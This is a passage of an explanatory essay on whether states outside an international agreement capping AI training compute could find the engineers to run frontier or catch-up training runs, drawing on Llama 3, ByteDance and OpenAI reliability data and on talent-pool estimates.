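# Engineering talent for frontier AI training runs, and whether states outside an agreement could attract it

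## What a frontier training run needs and what a haven state is

Developers build the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude through training runs. A training run is a very long calculation, on thousands of specialised chips, that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model predicts text well and can carry out tasks. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Some researchers fear that continued growth will lead to systems nobody can control, and they want states to agree to limit the size of runs. No such agreement is in force. If one were, a company or government that wanted to exceed the limit could train in a state that had refused to sign.

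Most of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cap the amount of computation in a training run, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt to frontier AI development. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and by default bar AI chips from going to states outside the agreement.

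A haven state is a state outside an agreement of this kind that could host frontier training. It may want its own model, or it may only want rent from a foreign developer. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares this to merchants avoiding a king's tax by landing a few miles along the coast. The comparison leaves out staffing, since the merchants' ships already had crews and a haven has to find engineers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that so few people can advance frontier AI that a handful of them moving to a non-member state would give programmes there disproportionate help. The team doesn't estimate how much a handful would add, which depends a good deal on what sort of run the haven attempts.

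### The size of a run

A standard approximation for the computation in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The 6 comes from counting. To make a prediction, the model multiplies and adds once per parameter for each token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. A model with 7 billion parameters that reads 1 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval under the MIRI draft. (Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and then N counts only that part.) The formula covers pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stages and all the experiments beforehand.

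The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of such figures. That is 500 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Like most such figures, it is an estimate, because companies have largely stopped publishing the inputs needed to calculate them. Even the records Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, so at that pace the largest run would have reached roughly 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the summer of 2026, but it is not publicly known whether any did.

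### Frontier-scale runs and catch-up runs

A frontier-scale training run uses about as much computation as the largest run so far, so the threshold rises each year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives a workable definition, counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training computation when it was released. A catch-up run reproduces a capability that others have already reached, using methods that are partly known.

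Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods and data improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. After three years at that rate, the same capability would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A haven might therefore be able to match the world's best model from a few years earlier without exceeding the ceiling.

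Frontier runs and catch-up runs require different skills. A frontier developer must make choices that nobody has yet made at that scale, so it needs researchers who can find out by experiment what will work, and a great many chips for those experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) includes an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A team that is catching up can skip much of this work. It knows that the goal is reachable, it can read papers and study models with published parameters, and it mostly needs engineers who can execute a known plan well.

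I would not lean too hard on this.

A team gets the threefold yearly saving only if it knows the improvements behind it, and companies now keep many of those to themselves. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing the work and never fully write it down. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that mid-sized democracies build a frontier model together, adds that governments might stop the release of strong open models on security grounds. An agreement that worked would have a similar effect, because its members would stop publishing better methods. The haven would be left with whatever was public when the agreement began, and to get past that point it would have to do frontier research of its own.

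### The jobs

Data engineers start the work by gathering web pages, books and computer code, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding the proportions of code, prose and different languages. A mistake here may show up only months later, when the model is unexpectedly bad at something. Most of the raw material is public, as Abecassis and colleagues point out. The expensive part is the material that companies pay experts to write or label and then keep private.

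Model designers then choose the number of parameters, how to arrange them and how much text to train on. They cannot test the options at full size, so they train a series of small models, plot how prediction error falls as computation grows, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. The hard part is judging which small-scale results will hold at full size, since some techniques help a small model and do nothing for a large one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that the small experiments come first because a developer wants to be sure of the algorithm before risking the large computation on it.

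Next the model has to fit on the machines. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80. The parameters alone need eleven chips, and training takes several times more memory than that. Distributed-training engineers write the software that divides the model and the text among thousands of chips and keeps the chips synchronized. They also have to prevent rounding errors. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and in one common 16-bit format 2,048 plus 1 comes out as 2,048. A sum across thousands of chips can lose small contributions this way without any error message, and a good programmer who has never worked at that scale has little reason to look for the problem.

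Cluster operators look after the chips, the network that joins them, the power and the cooling. Parts fail often in a job this large, as Meta found with Llama 3, and one faulty part can halt the whole run. The operators find the fault, replace the machine and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. They don't have to work for the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

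While pretraining runs, a few specialists watch the model's prediction error. If it suddenly jumps, the cause may be a broken chip, a bad stretch of text or a setting that changes the parameters too fast. Someone has to decide whether to wait for the run to recover or go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose the training done since. Practice on small models prepares people less well for this job than for the others.

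A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Post-training researchers first train it on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They spend much of their time designing the tasks and catching models that score well without doing them. Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of this stage was becoming comparable to that of pretraining, so a haven that recruited only pretraining experts would lack a large part of the necessary expertise.

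Evaluators write the tests, keep the test questions out of the training data, and measure checkpoints during the run. A haven government might skip tests for dangerous behaviour, but it would almost certainly still need tests of ability to know whether months of computation were going well.

One person can do more than one of these jobs, and a project can survive losing many of its staff. The core team is the smaller group without whom nobody could plan, start or rescue the run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the critical group is probably in the hundreds.

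### Four ways to get the people

A haven state can train engineers itself. Universities can teach the mathematics and programming, but engineers can gain experience of large runs only by working on them, and few employers conduct them. A haven that could not staff a run in the first two years of an agreement might well be able to by the fifteenth, and an agreement could last that long. Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt of possibly decades, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it unclear which conditions should end the limits.

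Hiring is faster. Abecassis and colleagues believe that mid-sized countries could "call home" leading researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited in the field come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But citations measure influence on research, not experience keeping a large cluster running, and a birthplace is weak evidence that somebody would move back. The home state, meaning the state whose nationals or residents the haven is trying to recruit, may also object. The MIRI team wants researchers who do banned work abroad to face a risk of arrest, and it wants members to fund safer jobs for former AI developers, which would raise what a haven has to pay.

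The third way is to open a laboratory where the specialists already live and connect it to chips in the haven. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement already covers a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and it makes each member state responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory. The laboratory is therefore safe only in a country that has also stayed out of the agreement, or in a member state that does not enforce it.

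The state can also rely on a foreign partner's staff. A cloud company may run the data centre, and a foreign developer may bring its own team and train its own model. This is the fastest way to get a haven working, but it leaves the state with the least capability of its own. The partner's home state can order the partner to leave, and the staff will take their know-how with them unless local engineers have worked beside them long enough to take over.

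### The binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input that limits how large a training run can be. Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips, has electricity for 60,000 of them, and employs a team that can keep 30,000 working together on one job. Its largest possible run uses 30,000 chips. People are the binding constraint, so more chips or electricity would not make the run larger. If the state then hires engineers who can handle 80,000 chips, the run can grow to 60,000, and electricity becomes the binding constraint.

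In practice, these inputs can partly substitute for one another. A better team gets more useful work out of the same chips, and a developer with plenty of chips can make up for weaker methods. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the publication Transformer that xAI had done something like this with Grok 4, spending heavily to force a result. A state with few chips could in principle make up for this by running them for years, but Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months stops making sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it.

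Chips have been the scarce input at the leading companies, at least at times. OpenAI, for example, already had the engineers for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. But Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that such a run would have tied up about half of them for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments.

A haven could run short of engineers before it runs short of chips. The MIRI team expects export controls to deprive non-members of new chips, and expects the chips they already hold to wear out or become obsolete, which takes a few years. A state that had filled its data centres before the agreement began would have chips and power for that long, and the size of its training runs might then depend on how many engineers it could find.

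## What broke in Meta's Llama 3 run and who repaired it

Meta's pretraining of Llama 3, a family of language models it released in 2024, is still the best-documented case of a large training cluster failing and recovering. Developers have since built clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and several tools that Meta's engineers had to write themselves are now free to download. A haven that started running 16,000 chips today would still encounter most of the faults that Meta's team counted.

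*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on up to 16,384 H100 chips. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected stops, and failures in the chips' main memory caused another 72. The next most common causes were software bugs (54), network switches and cables (35) and unplanned maintenance on single machines (32). The rest had rarer causes, such as power supply failures. In total, chips and the parts inside them caused 268 of the unexpected stops, or 64%. The paper gives 58.7%, apparently because it misprints 148 out of 419 as 30.1% instead of 35.3%.

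One broken chip can stop all the others because they work in step. Each chip calculates corrections to the parameters from its own share of the text, the chips pool their corrections, and none can begin the next step until the pooling is finished. If a chip drops out, the whole job has to restart from its last checkpoint, with another server (a machine holding eight chips) replacing the one that contains the broken chip.

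Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the other stops. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a cluster makes useful progress, stayed above 90%. The run therefore lost less than 130 of its 1,296 hours, an average of under 17 minutes for each of the 466 stops. That time included detecting the fault, finding the machine, restarting, and repeating the work done since the last checkpoint.

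The three interventions are a poor guide to how many people the run needed. The automation relied on tools that Meta's engineers had already built, including a job scheduler, a storage system, a modified version of Nvidia's communication library, and software that records what every chip was doing when a job froze. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025), which describes a later version of the communication library alone, has 38 authors. If a haven hired three excellent troubleshooters but gave them none of these tools, they would be restarting jobs day and night.

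### More chips, more failures

The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 1,296 hours, or one about every 3.1 hours. With 16,384 chips running, that means each chip would work for an average of roughly 50,700 hours, or nearly six years, between failures. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* starts from almost the same figure. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours between hardware failures in the Llama 3 run, but that is 1,296 divided by 466, which includes the planned stops.

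The failure rate per chip varies a good deal between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on only 1,024 chips, which is about six times Llama 3's rate per chip. Llama 3 ran on production machines that Meta had set up for reliability. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of smaller models, whose developers expected more faulty chips because their cluster was brand new. A haven would probably start closer to their position than to Meta's.

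How much time each failure costs depends partly on how often the system saves a checkpoint. Let *s* be the time training pauses for a save, *T* the interval between saves, *M* the average time between failures and *R* the time a restart takes. Then

share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M) + R/M

The first term is the pause for saving. The second is repeated work, because a failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints. Saving more often raises the first and lowers the second, and their sum is smallest when

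T = √(2 × s × M)

Engineers call this the Young and Daly formula. The examples below use the failure rate from the Llama 3 run and assumed times for saving and restarting.

| Chips | Time between failures | Pause to save | Time to restart | Best interval between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 min | 30 s | 5 min | 13.6 min | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 min | 30 s | 5 min | 5.5 min | 35% |
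| 100,000 | 30 min | 1 s | 1 min | 1 min | 7% |

Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess for how long a simple system would take to save a checkpoint. A checkpoint takes about 16 bytes per parameter, according to Lockwood, whose website covers large computing systems, so the big Llama model needs about 6.5 terabytes. Meta's storage could sustain 2 terabytes a second. At that speed a save would take a little over three seconds, but real saves rarely reach the maximum. In Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a Korean cluster, checkpoint writes averaged 16% of the storage system's maximum speed. At that fraction, Meta's save would take about 20 seconds.

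The formula is less exact once losses are large. *SPARe* (2026) gives a different one for clusters where restarts, more than repeated work, eat up the time:

T = s + √(s² + 2s(M + R))

In the second row this moves the best interval from 5.5 minutes to 6.5. The choice of formula therefore matters much less than cutting the restart from five minutes to one, as in the third row, and that takes engineers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has come close to a one-minute restart. In tests on 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues reduced the pause for saving checkpoints to about 0.02 seconds by copying them to the memory of other machines while training continued. They also restarted a job after a code change in 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for tearing it down and queuing it again.

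Restarts get slower as clusters grow, unless someone redesigns the process. Si and colleagues report that Nvidia's standard communication library takes more than four minutes to set up the connections among 96,000 chips, and that they made this up to 11 times faster. Part of the delay came from computation that grew with the square of the number of chips. They also found a fault that could not have appeared on a small cluster: above about 64,000 connections, a queue overflowed and the system dropped some of them without reporting an error.

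Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report how this looks at Meta now. They put failures at one every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, and a restart of the whole job at up to 10 minutes even after much work to shorten it. That leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Their remedy divides the job among 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 chips. When a chip fails, its copy stops and the other 11 continue. In the one test they ran at full size, losing and restoring a copy stalled the whole job for about 3 minutes. Out of 18 minutes, the cluster would then work at full strength for 8 and with 11 copies for 7, so effective training time becomes

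(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

(The published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic. The same team counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 chips, and kept effective training time between 95% and 97%. If each server holds eight chips, that rate implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips, and even ten-minute restarts would leave 80% of the time for training. A cluster spread over four buildings could well fail more often than a smaller one, but the 44% still looks more like a bad case than an unavoidable result of size.

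By the same arithmetic, the harm a shortage of skilled operators does to a haven depends on how many chips it uses. Suppose its staff need an hour for every restart. On 16,384 chips, failing as often as Meta's did, they would lose about a third of the time, and a four-month run would take six. The extra two months would be expensive, but the run would finish. On 100,000 chips failing at the same rate per chip, the next failure would come before the restart was over, and the run would make no progress.

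### Faults that give no error message

A slow chip is harder to deal with than a dead one, which the system detects at once. The slow chip keeps working, and every other chip has to wait for it at each step. During the Llama 3 run, a single slow machine could hold back thousands of chips while looking like ordinary network delay. Meta's engineers wrote tools that ranked the most suspicious communications, so they needed to check only a few. They also had to know which variations in speed to ignore, since the whole cluster ran 1% to 2% slower or faster depending on the time of day, as midday heat affected the chips.

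Slowdowns often have causes other than faulty hardware. Lablup cites one study in which slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed them by about 35% on average. In a second study it cites, 42.5% of jobs slowed down, mostly because of how engineers had divided the work, along with pauses while software cleaned up memory, so replacing machines would not have fixed them.

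Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Because the chips pool their corrections, one wrong number can spread to the entire model in a single step. Such corruption caused only 6 of the 419 interruptions to Llama 3, but on Meta's later job with 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of 678 interruptions to corruption and related numerical errors. All 37 came from seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers identified the server that held those parameters and used diagnostic tools to confirm that it was faulty.

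Sometimes the first sign of a problem is that the prediction error jumps, which engineers call a loss spike, or becomes NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer gives when a calculation has no valid result. Llama 3 had few loss spikes. To fix the problem, engineers may skip a batch of text, change a training setting, go back to older code or remove a server, depending on the cause.

An engineer also can't tell from the symptom whether to look at the machines or the code. Wan and colleagues sorted one month of failures in ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 chips. Of 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access, the engineers' own code caused 41 and the infrastructure caused 21. Of 26 jobs that froze, code caused 5 and infrastructure caused 21. They traced three NaN failures to infrastructure and one to code.

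Si and colleagues describe a typical case in which a developer's job stopped with a timeout in the communication library, which looks like a network fault. Their analysis tool checked how far each chip had got and showed that all but one in the group had begun the last exchange of data. The remaining chip had frozen earlier because of a bug in the model's code. Without the tool, the developer would have had to add logging by hand, run the job again and read the output.

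### Finding one bad machine

ByteDance's procedure for a run that starts producing NaN values shows what an engineer does, although software now performs most of the steps. The system first stops the job, runs Nvidia's diagnostic program on the machines, and tests the connections within and between them. In ByteDance's experience, the Nvidia program finds only 70% of silent corruption. Next, every machine trains the same small model for one step on the same input. Healthy machines produce outputs that match to the last bit, so any machine whose output differs must be removed.

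If all the answers match, the system restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the fault returns, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code, in case a recent change is to blame. Only when that fails too does it begin a search by groups. Take 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

1. Divide them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and let each group run a shortened copy of the job. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails.
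2. Divide them again, this time by the remainder after dividing the machine's number by six. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.
3. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, so remove it.

This works if only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is usual. The fault must also appear during the test, and some don't. One of ByteDance's corrupting chips went wrong only with certain types of data, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find it.

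When a job freezes, the system compares what the software on each machine was doing at that moment, finds the machines that differ from the majority, and removes the whole group they belong to. In one incident it removed six machines and training continued. Engineers tested the six in the background for several days and found that two had defective chips. The system removes machines before engineers diagnose the fault because leaving thousands of chips idle wastes far more computing time than removing a few healthy ones by mistake.

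A team needs spare machines to work this way, though a large cluster needs proportionally fewer. ByteDance allows four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open model trained on 60 machines with 480 chips. Its developers also kept four spares, and they had hardware trouble almost every week.

With these methods ByteDance reached an effective training time of up to 97% on a three-month job with 9,600 chips. Across 19 jobs of at least that size, removing a machine that constant monitoring had flagged resolved about a third of failures, and trying again resolved another 23%. Barely 1% required the search by groups, but these rare cases took longer to resolve. The system dealt with a chip memory error in 10 seconds on average and with a NaN failure in about 71 minutes.

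Over three months, 17% of ByteDance's recorded incidents were engineers stopping a job to change its code or data, rather than faults. These changes make a run faster, but some also break it. Late in the two large jobs that Wan and colleagues follow, a new feature for training on long texts caused several failures. Software can restore an earlier version of the code and keep the chips running, but someone still has to work out why the new code failed.

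### What a newcomer can copy

A few years ago, a newcomer had few automatic recovery systems to copy. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the usual training software had none, and developers mostly restarted interrupted jobs by hand. The Salamandra team still submitted a new job by hand after each error, and it was able to train its models this way because it used only a few hundred chips.

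Much more is public now. PyTorch's *Distributed checkpoint*, part of the most widely used training software, lets a job resume while the system is still writing the checkpoint. Meta has released the code of its communication library. The American government's Argonne National Laboratory has a course, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), that spends about an hour on keeping a run going, with lessons from real runs on its own machines. A newcomer still has trouble choosing among the methods. *FailBench*, which appeared only in October 2026, reports that no earlier published study was known to have compared them on the same cluster. Its testing software is public, so a haven could run the comparison itself.

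Engineers can rehearse some of this work without any AI chips. Meta's engineers imitate a cluster of 96,000 chips on 3,072 ordinary servers by replacing the calculations with stand-ins and keeping the coordination software. They found the dropped connections this way. In another rehearsal, Salpekar and colleagues found that the copies of the model took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were still healthy, and reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. A haven waiting for its chips could train its operators on something similar, but they would not learn about faulty chips or silent corruption, because the imitation does none of the real arithmetic.

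Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs, because checkpoints kept in the chips' own memory would allow training on millions of them. The evidence from ByteDance and Meta fits this as a claim about what is technically possible, but does not show that any buyer of a million chips could do it. Both companies had run large jobs for years before they achieved their results, and Meta's figures dropped again when it moved from 32,000 chips to 100,000.

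The Korean cluster is a better guide to a newcomer's first year. It had 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips, then very new, and from August to December 2025 it trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. Automatic restarts got the job running again in only 4 of 12 series of attempts, and manual restarts had a lower success rate, 12.5%. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job, often because it was slow. Nobody was measuring the speed of each step, so operators noticed slowness only by comparing one session with the next. Training once had to wait more than eight hours for the data to load.

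The storage system had a bottleneck that appeared on 60 machines but not in tests on two to four. Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software, writes that no single team could have isolated it. Five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage maker VAST Data, found it together by watching the same measurements. If an agreement were in force, a haven could still download everything Meta has published. It would probably not get that kind of help from its suppliers, because a member state that bans the sale of chips to a haven also has strong reason to ban its companies from repairing them there.

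## How many people can run frontier pretraining

In April 2025 OpenAI published a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who trained GPT-4.5, a model meant to go well beyond GPT-4. Two staffing figures from it have circulated since: that the work took hundreds of people, and that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. The second figure came from Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side.

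Written versions of the conversation differ on which model took hundreds of people. In some, the remark is about GPT-4. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, has "hundreds of people almost all of OpenAI's effort" for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is likelier, because it was the subject of the conversation and *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) also gives hundreds for it. If so, the figure of hundreds is for a training run OpenAI was doing for the first time, while the figure of five to ten is for repeating a smaller one it had already done.

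### What the five to ten would start with

First, they would have OpenAI's software. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the system it used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers had to spread the run over several, and they changed how the system stores and moves the training state. GPT-4.5 was meant to be a tenfold step up from GPT-4, so a system that can train it can easily handle a run the size of GPT-4's.

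They would also have a cluster that other people had already debugged. New generations of hardware fail often at first, then less often as engineers learn what goes wrong. GPT-4.5 was trained during that early period. According to Lockwood, who published excerpts from the conversation, the team's status tracker initially estimated that the run would take something like two years, and the estimate fell as engineers fixed problems while the model trained. Ten people with a fixed plan could hardly have made those fixes.

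OpenAI began work on the GPT-4.5 training run about a year before it started, and did several very large trial runs to find problems early. The people designing the model and the people designing the system worked closely together for six to nine months before the run began. Anyone retraining GPT-4 can skip most of this because the settings that worked are already recorded.

OpenAI also has the data, including data for testing. Engineers judge a pretraining run partly by how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Text from the internet is a poor test because copies of it tend to turn up in the training data. OpenAI's best test text is its own internal code, which it knows is not on the internet. A haven would have to find equally private and varied text before it could trust its own measurements.

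The skills people gain from recent practice are harder to list. The panel said that about half of the things that looked really bad during the run turned out to be fine. Someone who has watched a few of these runs has a sense of when to leave one alone. A beginner may stop a healthy run or let a failing one continue for a week.

So Paino's figure is closer to the number of people OpenAI would have to reassign than to the number a new organisation would have to hire. OpenAI's other staff would still keep the storage running and answer questions. A haven attempting the same run to catch up would have some advantages that OpenAI lacked when it trained GPT-4, such as better chips and free recovery software, but it would not have those supporting staff.

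### The torch.sum bug

The best-known episode in the conversation is about a bug during the GPT-4.5 run. Engineers were chasing several problems that appeared to be separate. Some were crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access, and others were signs that a calculation had gone wrong. The crashes were rare, perhaps one in every hundred or thousand training steps, and Tootoonchian said a rate like that is very easy to dismiss.

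A software bug that occasionally crashes a training run is easy to miss, partly because hardware fails about as often. If a step takes 15 seconds (an assumed figure), one crash per thousand steps means one about every four hours, and one per hundred means one every 25 minutes. Engineers could spend months mistaking these crashes for the ordinary hardware failures of a large cluster, while the run kept restarting from its checkpoints.

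The team kept looking for the cause. At one meeting the engineers voted on the most likely explanation, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up a list of numbers. OpenAI wrote most of its routines for the chips itself but used PyTorch's for minor operations where speed hardly mattered. Certain rare patterns of data made torch.sum run code that almost no other user ever reached, and that code accessed the wrong memory. An engineer found the bug by reading through the code, and a one-line fix also made the other unexplained problems disappear.

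The vote was reasonable, because by ByteDance's count the engineers' own code had caused most crashes of this type. Hardly anyone would first suspect the addition function in the most widely used training library.

OpenAI had enough people for several to work on a fault that wasn't stopping the run while others kept the run going. It had also built tools to tell a hardware fault from corrupted data or a coding mistake. One person solved the problem, which seems to favour a small team, but a team of ten in a haven would probably have restarted the job and moved on. Whether that would have ruined the model depends on how many of the wrong calculations did harm without causing a crash, which the panel did not estimate.

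### The Gemini 3 team

Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 model, gave a more precise figure on *The MAD Podcast* in December 2025. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* quotes him as saying that "maybe 150-200 people" work on pretraining day to day, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation. TeamDay's account is machine-written and misspells his name, so the quotation may not be exact. The "maybe" also suggests that he was estimating.

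The range is narrower in scope than OpenAI's "hundreds", which may explain part of the difference. It covers only people who work on pretraining every day. It excludes post-training researchers and, presumably, the staff who design Google's chips and run its data centres. A haven that bought its chips and rented a finished data centre could avoid employing most of the chip and data centre staff itself, but its suppliers would still have to employ them.

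In another respect, 150 to 200 is more people than a haven would need. Borgeaud described much of the daily work as running experiments, monitoring them and collecting the results, which is how a developer improves its methods for the next model. A haven that only wanted to execute a known plan could skip much of this work. He also said that coordinating so many people is complicated, and that his team often accepts slightly worse performance for a simpler method because complexity slows down everyone else. A smaller team would have less to coordinate, and could simplify its methods further by accepting a weaker model.

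### Estimates of the worldwide pool

Nobody has counted the people who can run frontier pretraining. The figures in circulation are impressions from people who recruit for this work, and those people differ in whom they include.

In *The AI Talent Wars Are Just Getting Started*, Heath (2024) asked Naveen Rao, vice president of AI at the software company Databricks, whether fewer than 1,000 people in the world had the research skills to create a new frontier model, and Rao said yes. People now repeat this as Rao's estimate, but Heath supplied the number, and Rao gave no basis for agreeing. Rao knows the market because he helps recruit for Databricks, which bought his previous company, a firm that trained models, but he also has a reason to describe the people he hires as rare.

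Later in the interview, Rao said that more people can now build and manage the infrastructure for large models, while top researchers remain very hard to find. His figure of under 1,000 therefore covers researchers. It probably leaves out many of the engineers who keep a cluster running, whom a haven would also need.

A 2025 Reuters story carried by Gulf Times drew on more people and reported a wider range, with eight sources putting the elite group at anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. Their answers rested on a belief that a very small number of individuals have contributed so much to language models that they can determine whether one succeeds or fails. Altman expressed the same belief in 2023 when he wrote of engineers 10,000 times as good as the average. These estimates count stars, so they may leave out an engineer who can find one bad machine among two thousand, even though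 a run can fail without her.

Pay suggests that the top group is small, but not how small. Sources told Reuters that Google DeepMind had offered top researchers $20 million a year, when top engineers at big technology companies averaged about $540,000 in salary and shares. Companies don't pay 37 times that average for people they can easily replace, though they sometimes pay it to keep someone away from a rival.

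Efrati wrote in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI* that the world's experts in developing cutting-edge large models would barely fit on the bleachers of a typical high school gym. This is a figure of speech, but it suggests hundreds of people, or perhaps a couple of thousand. Scher and colleagues guess that the critical group numbers in the hundreds, which falls within the same range.

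### An older estimate, and what money can replace

In 2022, Ben Cottier estimated how many experts were needed to replicate GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in 2020, rather than how many experts existed. He put the core team for the original at 25 people working for 92 days. Meta's replication, OPT-175B, took 11 people and 78 days. By then, Meta had faster chips and public software for dividing a model among them.

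Cottier also tried to work out how far money could stand in for skill. He reasoned that a better team wastes less computation in ways that can be measured, and combined them into one number:

F = U / (K × D)

U is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. K is the total computation the project uses, including failed attempts and experiments, divided by the computation in the final run. D is the fraction of the cloud provider's list price that the team pays. At list price and full theoretical speed, GPT-3's computation would have cost about $820,000 on 2022 chips. A team's F must be at least that cost divided by its budget.

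With $1 million to spend, a team needs an F of 0.82. It could reach this by running its chips at half their theoretical speed, using twice the final run's computation in total, and owning hardware that costs 30% of the list price, which gives 0.5 / (2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.83. Cottier thought only the leading laboratories could manage this. With $10 million, the team needs an F of only 0.082. It could reach this by running its chips at 30% of full speed, using five times the final run's computation in total, and paying 63% of the list price, which gives 0.3 / (5 × 0.63) ≈ 0.095. He judged that four people could do this if they had two years of full-time experience between them with models of a few billion parameters.

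This result is encouraging for a rich haven, because with ten times the money, four people with modest experience could do a job that otherwise took the world's best laboratories. But GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1/1,600 of the estimate for Grok 4. The formula also assumes that every run eventually finishes, so a weak team only has to spend more. That is roughly true on a thousand chips, but on 100,000, a team that needs an hour for each restart cannot finish the run, however much it spends.

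Cottier also guessed how many more developers would produce models like GPT-3 by August 2024. He expected about 100 based on cost alone, but reduced that to 20 after allowing for talent, an adjustment he called intuitive. This is relevant to haven states because it is the only number in these estimates for how many would-be developers a lack of people might stop. He thought access to computation was the larger obstacle.

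### Counting teams

Counting teams is in some ways better than counting individuals, because people who have carried out a large training run together are more useful than the same number of strangers. Teams are also easier to count, up to a point.

The first threshold is 10^25 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI, xAI and Meta have passed it. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Google and Anthropic don't publish their figures, but it would be very surprising if their current models were below the threshold.

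ByteDance is a less obvious member of the group. Its engineers reported a three-month job on 9,600 chips without giving the total computation. If each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second, about what Meta's did, the job came to

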